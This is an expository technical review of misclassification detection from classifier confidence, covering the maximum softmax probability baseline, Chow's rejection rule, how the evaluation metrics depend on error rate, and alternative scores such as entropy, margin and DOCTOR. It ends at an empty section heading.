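# Misclassification detection from classifier confidence: when it outperforms simple baselines

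## What is misclassification detection, and why is the simple baseline hard to beat?

Misclassification detection is the task of estimating how likely each prediction of a trained classifier is to be wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a news story, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy measures how often it is right over a whole test set, but does not show which predictions to trust. In a radiology department or on an inspection line, somebody has to decide for each image whether to act on the classifier's output or pass the image to a person. The problem is also called failure prediction, error detection or, when the system may decline to answer, selective classification or classification with a reject option.

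*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a typical example. Its classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 9,292 of 10,000 test images correctly. The other 708 predictions look just like the correct ones. A misclassification detector has to find these errors without the true labels, using only what the classifier computed while making its predictions. It gives each prediction a score, which should be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

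### From logits to a decision

For each input a neural network classifier first computes one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. The detector then classifies that prediction as correct or incorrect. The simplest detector uses the largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as its confidence score.

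Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and one photograph gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat" and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.67. The system accepts a prediction if its MSP reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise flags the photograph for human review, so it would accept this one at a threshold of 0.6 but flag it at 0.8. The threshold doesn't change the prediction itself. Raising it sends more photographs for review, including some that were classified correctly, but if the score is useful, it also leaves fewer errors among the accepted predictions.

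The exponential makes the MSP sensitive to the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the classes in the same order, with "cat" first, but raises the MSP to 0.87. Whether the old or the new value better matches how often the classifier is right is a question of calibration, which is easy to confuse with detection.

### Calibration and unknown inputs

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. A classifier can be good at either calibration or error detection without being good at the other. If it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.93 and was right 93% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors. If it instead gave 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one, it would be badly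 calibrated, since its predictions at 0.98 would always be wrong, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

Misclassification detection depends on the order of the confidence scores, which the usual calibration methods barely change. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. With three or more classes, changing the constant can swap the order of an input with one close rival class and an input with two. The statement by Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, that temperature scaling leaves the MSP ranking unchanged is therefore strictly true only for two classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) are more careful in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. They find that calibration by a monotone rescaling rarely changes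 the ranking, and so does little for a system that must choose which predictions to accept.

The other neighbouring task is out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data, especially inputs from a class the classifier never learned. The classifier may not be uncertain about how to label such an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat–dog classifier that is shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to share some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence. A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar kinds of input. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to assign. When the researchers paired such photographs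 with images from unknown classes, scores computed from the logits ranked the unknown image as more uncertain in only about six pairs out of ten.

A deployed classifier may encounter inputs from unknown classes, which it must misclassify, as well as make errors on known classes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) therefore use one score and threshold to decide whether an input belongs to a known class, and another to decide whether to trust the label. Methods designed for the first decision tend to be poor at the second. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that unknown-input detectors that use a network's internal features are consistently worse than MSP at finding errors on known classes. Many methods claimed to beat the baseline were originally developed to detect unknown inputs.

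### Why the maximum probability is strong in theory

The theory predates modern neural network classifiers. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff (1970)* then set out the optimal rejection rule, which later authors call Chow's rule.

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and a rejection some amount $c$ between 0 and 1. Write $q_k$ for the true probability of class $k$ given the input. A system that answers with class $\hat{y}$ runs an expected cost of $1 - q_{\hat{y}}$, which is simply its chance of being wrong. A system that declines to answer pays $c$. The cheapest policy is to answer with the most probable class and to reject whenever

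$$1 - \max_k q_k > c.$$

If an error is five times as bad as a rejection, the system should accept predictions whose probability of being right is above 0.8. It should therefore send the cat photograph to a person, provided that the classifier's confidence of 0.67 is the true probability that its prediction is right.

Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the top probability falls. At $c = 0.2$, for example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* points out that top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Many users cannot choose a value for $c$. They would rather fix the error rate they can tolerate among accepted predictions and accept as many as possible, or fix the share to accept and minimise the error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both aims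 lead to the same strategy as Chow's, which is to order the inputs by their chance of error and reject those above a cutoff, with a random choice for ties at the cutoff. The result holds for any fixed classifier, including one whose predictions are not the best available.

If a classifier's softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, one minus the MSP would be the exact chance of error for every input, and no detector could rank predictions better on average. Using internal features or training a second model on past mistakes would not help, because both rely on the same input, which the true probabilities already fully take into account. Even this ideal detector would miss errors. If "cat" is right with probability 0.67 for photographs of a certain kind, about a third of those predictions are wrong, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them from the correct ones. The argument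 also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences (2025)* states the rule more generally, replacing the chance of error with the expected loss, which the largest probability alone may not determine.

There is a good reason to expect softmax outputs to come near the true probabilities. Most classifiers learn by minimising the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct class. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, recall that this loss is strictly proper: its expected value reaches its minimum only where the outputs equal the true probabilities, and any departure adds

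$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

to it. Training thus pushes the outputs towards the very quantity that Chow's rule requires. Putting the softmax estimates where the rule has the unknown true probabilities is the "plug-in rule", and for ordinary classification, as *Soft Dice Confidence (2024)* sets out, the result is the MSP detector. So the baseline, crude as it looks, is an estimate of the optimum.

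### Where the theory gives way

In practice, the assumption that the outputs equal the true probabilities fails because training data are finite, the model may be too simple, and optimisation stops short of the minimum. Not all of the resulting errors give another detector information it can use, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues distinguish two kinds.

Calibration loss arises when the stated confidence differs from the average frequency among the inputs that receive it. As long as higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy, the ranking is sound and rescaling can correct the confidence values. Grouping loss arises when inputs share one score but have different true probabilities. The researchers give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group might consist of two equal subgroups, one in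 which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The prediction "cancer" is then always right in the first subgroup and wrong 80% of the time in the second, although the MSP is 0.6 for everyone. *Experts Don't Cheat (2024)* gives a simpler example, in which a predictor may assign heads a probability of 50% either because the coin is fair or because the predictor cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

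An additional signal that distinguished the two subgroups would improve the ranking, which no rescaling of the MSP could do. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift, when the data in use differed from the training data. Shin and Kim describe a geometric reason why such groups can form. In one image network with 768 penultimate features (the internal activations from which the last layer computes the logits), a small change in any of 767 directions leaves the MSP the same to a first approximation. Two inputs can therefore have the same MSP but differ widely inside the network. That difference may be unrelated to errors, and Shin and Kim call the blind spot only a necessary condition for a useful second signal.

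Rabanser and Papernot compared real selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. They bounded the gap by a sum of terms for ranking error, labels that the input does not determine, the classifier's own limits, small samples, and imperfect optimisation and distribution shift. Ranking error, where wrong predictions get higher confidence than correct ones, is the only term a detector can reduce without changing the classifier. A large gap therefore does not prove that a better confidence score would close it.

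Statisticians knew about this weakness well before deep learning. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability (2000)* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The theoretical case for MSP also assumes that inputs come from known classes, and inputs from unknown classes cause worse failures than estimation errors do. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection (2023)* constructs cases in which the best policy accepts every input that Chow's rule would reject, and others in which it rejects every input that the rule would accept.

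### The study that set the baseline

The use of MSP as a baseline for neural networks dates to October 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well it detects errors and unfamiliar inputs. For errors, they ran each trained classifier on its test set and recorded the softmax probability of each predicted class, which required no further training. They then measured how well this probability separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

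The image tasks used handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The language tasks were classifying film reviews, newsgroup posts, and Reuters news stories, and tagging parts of speech in newspaper text and tweets. The speech recognition task tested only the detection of unfamiliar inputs, such as recordings with added street noise, because a transcript can be partly wrong rather than simply correct or incorrect.

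Two of the text classifiers illustrate the results. Both are one-layer networks that read a story as an unordered bag of words. One sorted stories into six subjects and the other into forty. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and its chance level is 0.5. AP-Error is the average precision in finding the wrong predictions, and its chance level is about the error rate.

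| Classifier | Error rate | AUROC | AP-Error (chance level) | Mean MSP of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters 6 | 2.53% | 0.89 | 0.35 (0.025) | 0.77 |
| Reuters 40 | 7.55% | 0.91 | 0.45 (0.076) | 0.62 |

In about nine pairs out of ten, the correct prediction had the higher MSP. Yet the wrong predictions on Reuters 6 had an average MSP of 0.77, which should not be read as a 77% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel stressed that MSP is misleading on its own but useful for comparing predictions. The two AP-Error values can't be compared directly, because the value expected by chance is three times as high on Reuters 40. The Reuters 6 results are also based on few errors. The full collection held nearly 8,000 stories before two subjects were removed, so an error rate of 2.53% would mean only about 200 errors even if every story had been a test example.

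On the image tasks, AUROC fell as the error rate rose, from 0.97 for the digits (1.69% errors) to 0.87 for CIFAR-100 (20.7%). On the film reviews, AUROC was lower than for CIFAR-100, at 0.82, even though the error rate was only 11.9%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a competitor to the baseline, an extra network component that learned to tell clean inputs from distorted ones. On one set of speech tests, it raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97. But all the gains they reported for it were in detecting unfamiliar or distorted inputs, not misclassifications. They asked later researchers to test new detectors on a variety of tasks and to report the underlying classifier's accuracy, since any detector gets a perfect AP-Error if the classifier is always wrong. Ten years later, Shin and Kim, Kalita and Singh, and Gogulapati still used MSP as the reference point for their detectors in papers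 from late 2026.

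## How are detectors scored, and what does the classifier's error rate do to the score?

Scores other than AP-Error can also depend on the classifier's accuracy. A detector that separates correct from wrong predictions equally well on two classifiers can still get very different scores because one classifier makes more errors.

### Precision and recall at one threshold

Once a user has fixed a threshold, the detector flags some predictions and accepts the rest. Recall is the share of all errors that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of all correct predictions that it flags. Neither depends on how common errors are, since the first concerns only wrong predictions and the second only correct ones. Precision, the share of flagged predictions that really are wrong, mixes the two groups. With recall $R$, false alarm rate $F$ and error rate $r$, it is

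$$\text{precision} = \frac{rR}{rR + (1-r)F}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of correct predictions. On 10,000 predictions it gives these results:

| Error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 999 | 0.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. But when the classifier's error rate is 20%, two out of three flagged predictions are wrong, while at 0.1% a reviewer has to check about 126 flagged predictions for each error found. The detector still helps at 0.1%, since a reviewer who picked predictions at random would have to check about 1,000.

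Some papers set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of correct predictions, then report the share of all errors that it accepts. This figure, often labelled FPR95, doesn't depend on the error rate either. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describes it as a common choice, alongside scores that cover all thresholds.

### AUROC and average precision

The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. If the score distributions for correct and wrong predictions each stay the same, neither axis depends on the classifier's error rate, so AUROC doesn't either. The detector in the table has only two levels, flagged and not flagged. If ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.85 in all four rows.

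AP-Error ranks predictions from least to most confident and averages the precision up to each error, so it changes with the error rate as precision does. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) points out that the positive class has to be stated because it sets the chance level. Some papers treat correct predictions as the positive class, in which case a random detector scores 0.99 when the classifier is 99% accurate.

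The definition of AUROC does not support Corbière's warning that the score will be close to 1 when errors are few, and that a badly ranked error will then hardly count. With ten errors, each carries a tenth of the AUROC, so a single error with higher confidence than every correct prediction lowers it by 0.1. The real weakness of AUROC is that it does not measure the absolute number of false alarms, and that number is what makes the last row of the table so discouraging.

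AP-Error depends on how many errors the classifier makes, so a higher value could mean better detection or just more errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that differences in average precision between models on one data set were typically about as large as the differences in their classification performance. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) report in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that AP-Error is typically highest early in training, when the classifier still gets many inputs wrong.

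### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the predictions a system accepts, called the selective risk, at each coverage $c$, where the system accepts the share $c$ of predictions with the highest confidence. If a user can review the least confident fifth of predictions, the curve at $c = 0.8$ gives the error rate in the rest. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a CIFAR-100 network with MSP as the confidence score. The error rate was about 29% across all predictions and about 6% in the more confident half.

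AURC is the average height of this curve over all coverages, so lower is better. A random detector leaves the error rate the same at every coverage and gets an AURC of $r$. A perfect detector puts all errors last. Its selective risk is zero up to a coverage of $1-r$, and beyond that the accepted predictions include a share $c-(1-r)$ of errors. Geifman and colleagues derived the lowest possible AURC from this:

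$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1} \frac{c-(1-r)}{c}\,dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

The lowest possible area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, is about 0.0025 for a classifier with a 7% error rate and 0.050 for one with a 30% error rate. An AURC of 0.050 would therefore be perfect for the second classifier but poor for the first, where a random detector gets 0.07.

To make results comparable across problems, Geifman and colleagues subtracted the optimal AURC and called the remainder the excess AURC, or e-AURC, so a perfect ranking scores zero at any error rate. (The e-AURC expression in the appendix of Jaeger and colleagues differs from this one and does not give a perfect ranking zero.) But a random detector has an e-AURC of $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate. This is 0.067 at an error rate of 7% and 0.25 at 30%, although the ranking is equally worthless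 in both cases. Shin and Kim chose e-AURC as their main score because they considered it comparable across networks of differing accuracy. It is more comparable than AURC, but its scale still depends on the error rate.

### Confident errors and AUGRC

AURC has another property, which is easy to miss. An error near the top of the ranking is among the accepted predictions at almost every coverage, and at low coverage there are few others to dilute it. If $t$ is an error's rank among $N$ predictions, counted from the most confident, it adds

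$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=t}^{N}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{N}{t}$$

to the AURC. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in first place counts about fourteen times as much as an error in the middle. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as an average loss with just such a logarithmic weight, which grows without limit towards the top of the ranking.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this weight as a flaw. Selective risk, they argue, is the right figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, because it gives the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong. An average over all thresholds should describe any prediction that enters the system, including those it will reject. They therefore replace selective risk with the probability that a prediction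 is both wrong and accepted, which they call generalized risk. The area under its curve is AUGRC. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle, and the area follows directly from AUROC and the error rate:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,r(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2.$$

The second term is the score a perfect detector would get. The first is the amount that bad ranking adds, and dividing it by $r(1-r)$ gives one minus AUROC. AUGRC improves if either AUROC or accuracy improves while the other stays the same.

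A system can get a better AURC than another even when both its accuracy and its AUROC are worse. Traub and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10 by comparing Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining, with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off. The Deep Gamblers system had the higher accuracy and the better AUROC, but the dropout system got the better AURC because a few of the Deep Gamblers system's 446 errors were made with high confidence. When the researchers looked at the images behind such errors, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

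They then ranked 13 detectors on six data sets by both scores. The top three differed between the two scores on five of the six data sets. On CIFAR-10, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers ranked eighth under AURC but third under AUGRC. MSP moved much less, keeping its place on four data sets and rising two places on the other two. The choice of score therefore matters more for deciding which new method is best than for ranking the baseline.

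The heavy weight on confident errors is sometimes reasonable. A user who accepts only the most confident tenth of predictions has good reason to care about errors there. But that user should look at the selective risk at 10% coverage, which an average over all coverages does not show.

Rounding can also lower the baseline's score by creating ties at the top of the ranking. When one logit is far above the rest, its softmax probability rounds to exactly 1, and all predictions with that value tie. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer that was 98.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its MSP had an AUROC of 0.949 when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32 bits, and 0.693 with 16. A new method could appear to beat MSP by nine points just because the softmax was computed in 32 bits.

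The scores below are for the detector from the first table, which catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of correct predictions. They assume that predictions are in random order within the flagged group and within the unflagged group.

| Error rate | AUROC | AP-Error | AURC | e-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.0084 |
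| 1% | 0.85 | 0.064 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.0068 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.00015 |

As errors become rarer, only AUROC stays the same. AP-Error falls, which makes the detector look worse. The three area scores also fall, but this makes the detector look better because lower is better for those scores.

### Methods that change the classifier

Many proposed methods change the base classifier by training it with a different loss, adding dropout or averaging several networks, and the new classifier makes different mistakes. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that each model then has its own detection problem, and that AUROC values from different problems are not comparable.

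Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tells apes from bears. Three methods assign the same confidence score to each image. The first makes the classifier less accurate, the second changes some predictions but not the accuracy, and the third changes no predictions. The AUROC values differ because the errors to be detected differ, and the first method gets the best value because the errors it adds are easy to detect.

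Ding, Liu and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019). They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and counted its least confident correct predictions among 10,000 test images as errors. The resulting classifier is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. The last column below is their AURC minus the optimum given by the formula above.

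| Errors added | Accuracy | AUROC | AP-Error | AURC | e-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.43 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.52 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.73 | 0.0046 | 0.0029 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.92 | 0.0061 | 0.0030 |

Adding 20 errors raised AP-Error by nine points. With 300 extra errors, AUROC and AP-Error both looked excellent, and e-AURC was slightly better than at the start. Only AURC correctly showed that the system had become worse.

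*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends AUROC against this example, arguing that the score should rise because the altered classifier's confidence does separate its errors from its correct predictions better. Across the paper's 484 trained models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. Less accurate models therefore have no general advantage. But a correlation near zero across hundreds of models does not rule out a large effect in one comparison, where a particular training method has changed which errors the model makes. Ding and colleagues also address a different question, which is what complete system a user should prefer, while the 2022 paper addresses how well a model's confidence separates its own correct predictions from its errors.

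Jaeger and colleagues take the user's perspective and argue that detection should prevent silent failures, meaning wrong predictions that the system accepts. A method can do this by detecting errors or by helping the classifier avoid them, but it can also cause new errors. Reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side shows these effects, but not how to weigh them when one method has better accuracy and another has better AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main score because it combines both in a single number. They also recommend keeping the architecture and training procedure the same for all methods as far as possible, so that any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the method itself.

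Jaeger and colleagues' main example is ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. Its developers had reported a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout with averaged softmax probabilities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage, but found that dropout had also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100 and, more narrowly, 0.00523 against 0.00532 on CIFAR-10. Traub and colleagues later found the same ranking using AUGRC, so dropout's lead does not depend on the extra weight AURC gives to confident errors.

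The objection to AURC is that it hides whether an improvement came from the classifier's accuracy or from its confidence score. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues' small convolutional network was 73.3% accurate and their vision transformer 91.6%. With MSP as the detector on both, AURC fell from 0.077 to 0.014, while AUROC rose only from 0.873 to 0.903. Most of the more than fivefold fall in AURC came from the transformer's higher accuracy. This is why Shin and Kim call raw AURC confounded by accuracy, and report AUGRC as a second score next to e-AURC. Jaeger and colleagues combine accuracy and confidence intentionally, and they are right to do so for choosing a complete system, but the combined score cannot show whether a new confidence score is better than MSP.

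Post-hoc methods avoid this difficulty because every detector is scored on the same errors of the same classifier. AURC and e-AURC then differ by a constant, so they rank detectors identically. AUGRC and AUROC also agree with each other, since with $r$ fixed, AUGRC depends only on AUROC. The two pairs can still disagree, but Ding and colleagues proved that at equal accuracy, one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere exactly when its risk–coverage curve is better everywhere. A disagreement therefore means that the curves cross. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that each detector is then better at some coverages, which AURC cannot show. A user who knows the coverage needed should compare the curves there.

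### How many errors a test needs

All these scores are estimates from a finite test set, and their accuracy depends mainly on how many errors the classifier makes on it. AUROC can be read as the average, over these errors, of the share of correct predictions that rank above each one. With ten errors, it is an average of ten numbers, even if there are thousands of correct predictions.

The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ from $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct predictions:

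$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_e-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_e\,n_c}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

The standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 on 10,000 predictions is about 0.065 if 10 predictions are wrong and 0.008 if 700 are wrong. The rough 95% interval is 0.77 to 1 (the maximum) with 10 wrong predictions and 0.885 to 0.915 with 700. The formula assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. Treating correct predictions as the positive class would change the standard errors to 0.029 and 0.004. Either way, the standard error is about seven to eight times as large with 10 wrong predictions as with 700.

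On Reuters news stories, the six-subject classifier made at most about 200 errors, so by the same calculation its AUROC of 0.89 has a standard error of at least 0.015. The difference between this AUROC and the forty-subject classifier's 0.91 could easily be due to chance.

Comparisons between two detectors are more precise when both are tested on the same predictions. If the test set contains unusually hard errors, both detectors score lower, and the difference between them changes less than either score does. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.065 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9. The difference then has a standard error of about 0.029, compared with 0.092 if the detectors were tested on separate sets of predictions. With ten errors, even this paired comparison could not reliably distinguish a gain of less than about 0.06 from chance. With 700 errors and the same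 correlation, that threshold would fall to about 0.007.

Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test set with replacement and recomputing both scores each time. Traub and colleagues did this 500 times per data set and tested whether one detector ranked consistently above another. Such a test needs some care because researchers choose how many sets to draw, and with enough of them even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Resampling also can't add errors that the original test set lacked.

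None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs. The same network retrained from a different random start makes somewhat different mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues averaged over five runs in most experiments, but used ten for a convolutional network on CAMELYON-17, a collection of tissue images, because its results varied so much between runs.

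## Can the classifier's outputs be read better than by their maximum?

A classifier with a thousand classes outputs a thousand probabilities, and MSP uses only the largest. Several detectors also use the others, or use the logits from which the probabilities are computed. These detectors add almost no computation, because the classifier has already computed their inputs. The additional outputs may also contain useful information that MSP lacks. Shin and Kim point out that in a network with 768 penultimate features and 1,000 classes, the full set of logits can preserve everything in the features. When it does, that information is lost only when MSP reduces the logits to one number.

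### Entropy, margin and DOCTOR

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, so its negative can serve as a confidence score. The margin, the difference between the two largest logits, equals the log of the ratio of the two largest probabilities and does not depend on the other classes.

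In 2021, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, in *DOCTOR*, proposed a score that sums the squared probabilities:

$$g = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

DOCTOR uses $g$, the chance that two labels drawn independently from the softmax output would agree. It rejects a prediction when $(1-g)/g$ exceeds a threshold. This ratio falls as $g$ rises, so the rule is equivalent to rejecting predictions with low $g$.

These scores can disagree about predictions that have the same MSP:

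| Softmax output | MSP | Entropy | DOCTOR's $g$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.10 |

Entropy and DOCTOR rank the prediction in the top row higher because the classifier has almost ruled out the third class, while the margin ranks the one in the bottom row higher because it has no close rival. If the probabilities were correct, both predictions would have a 40% chance of being wrong, and there would be no reason to rank one above the other. These scores can therefore improve on MSP only if the errors in the softmax outputs depend on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. That could happen if a classifier were overconfident mainly when the predicted class had one close rival.

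Granese and colleagues justified their score by showing that the true chance of error lies between $1-\sqrt{g}$ and $1-g$, give or take a term that grows as the softmax outputs depart from the true probabilities. For the cat photograph with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the limits are 0.29 and 0.49. The result supports $g$ as a reasonable score but gives no reason to prefer it to MSP, which is the best possible score if the outputs equal the true probabilities. If the outputs are far off, the extra term makes the limits too wide to be useful.

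### Why two classes leave nothing to gain

With two classes, MSP, entropy, margin and DOCTOR's score always rank predictions identically. If the MSP is $p$, the other probability must be $1-p$, so every score is a function of $p$ alone:

$$\text{margin} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad H = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad g = 1-2p(1-p).$$

Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}, \qquad -\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad 4p-2.$$

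For $p$ between ½ and 1, the derivatives of the margin and $g$ are positive and that of the entropy is negative, so the margin and $g$ rise with the MSP and entropy falls. All four scores therefore rank predictions by confidence in the same order, and they have the same AUROC and AURC on every two-class problem, apart from rounding. The other three scores can improve on the MSP only when there are at least three classes.

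### How temperature changes the ranking

The constant $T$ by which temperature scaling divides the logits also affects the ranking. If $\delta_k$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $k$, then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-\delta_k/T}}.$$

With two classes there is only one gap to a rival, and dividing it by $T$ cannot change the order of predictions. With three classes it can:

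| Gaps to the top class | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The order reverses at a temperature of about 0.72, because $T$ determines how much the weaker rival classes count. At very low temperatures, only the closest rival matters, and MSP ranks predictions in the same order as the margin. At very high temperatures, every class counts, and MSP ranks predictions by the top logit's lead over the average logit.

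In practice, fitting a temperature often has a tiny effect. Kalita and Singh did this for each of 16 convolutional networks, and the average AUROC of MSP was 0.876 both before and after. On one of their four data sets, it rose from 0.950 to 0.951.

### What DOCTOR gained in 2021

Granese and colleagues tested DOCTOR on four image collections and three collections of reviews. The image collections included TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. These are the AUROC values:

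| Data set | Accuracy | MSP | DOCTOR, outputs only | DOCTOR, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| TinyImageNet | 63% | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| SVHN | 96% | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.930 |
| Amazon Fashion | 85% | 0.874 | 0.897 | – |
| Amazon Software | 73% | 0.673 | 0.688 | – |
| IMDb | 90% | 0.837 | 0.844 | – |

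Using only the classifier's outputs, DOCTOR gained at most 0.002 in AUROC over MSP on images. Its reported gains on IMDb film reviews are larger, but they cannot come from a better ranking. IMDb has only two classes, positive and negative, so DOCTOR and MSP rank the predictions identically and must have the same AUROC.

The Amazon results have a similar problem. The researchers also tested a variant of DOCTOR that replaces $g$ with the MSP and therefore ranks predictions exactly as MSP does. Yet on Amazon Fashion they reported an AUROC of 0.897 for this variant and 0.874 for MSP. At thresholds that caught 95% of errors, the variant rejected 26% of correct predictions and MSP rejected 50%. On CIFAR-10, MSP had the higher AUROC, 0.938 compared with 0.685 for the variant. These differences must come from how the researchers computed these figures. One likely cause is that they tried too few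 thresholds, or too narrow a range, to trace the whole ROC curve.

The more credible gains are in the last column, where the researchers changed each pixel slightly, in a direction given by the gradient of the score, and ran the classifier again. This raised DOCTOR's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.012, but it requires access to the network's gradients as well as its outputs. The MSP variant also improved with altered inputs and a temperature of 1.5, reaching 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, so part of DOCTOR's lead over plain MSP did not come from squaring the probabilities. The researchers assumed that no validation data were available and chose the settings that did well on average across the test sets, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

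### Learning which classes get confused

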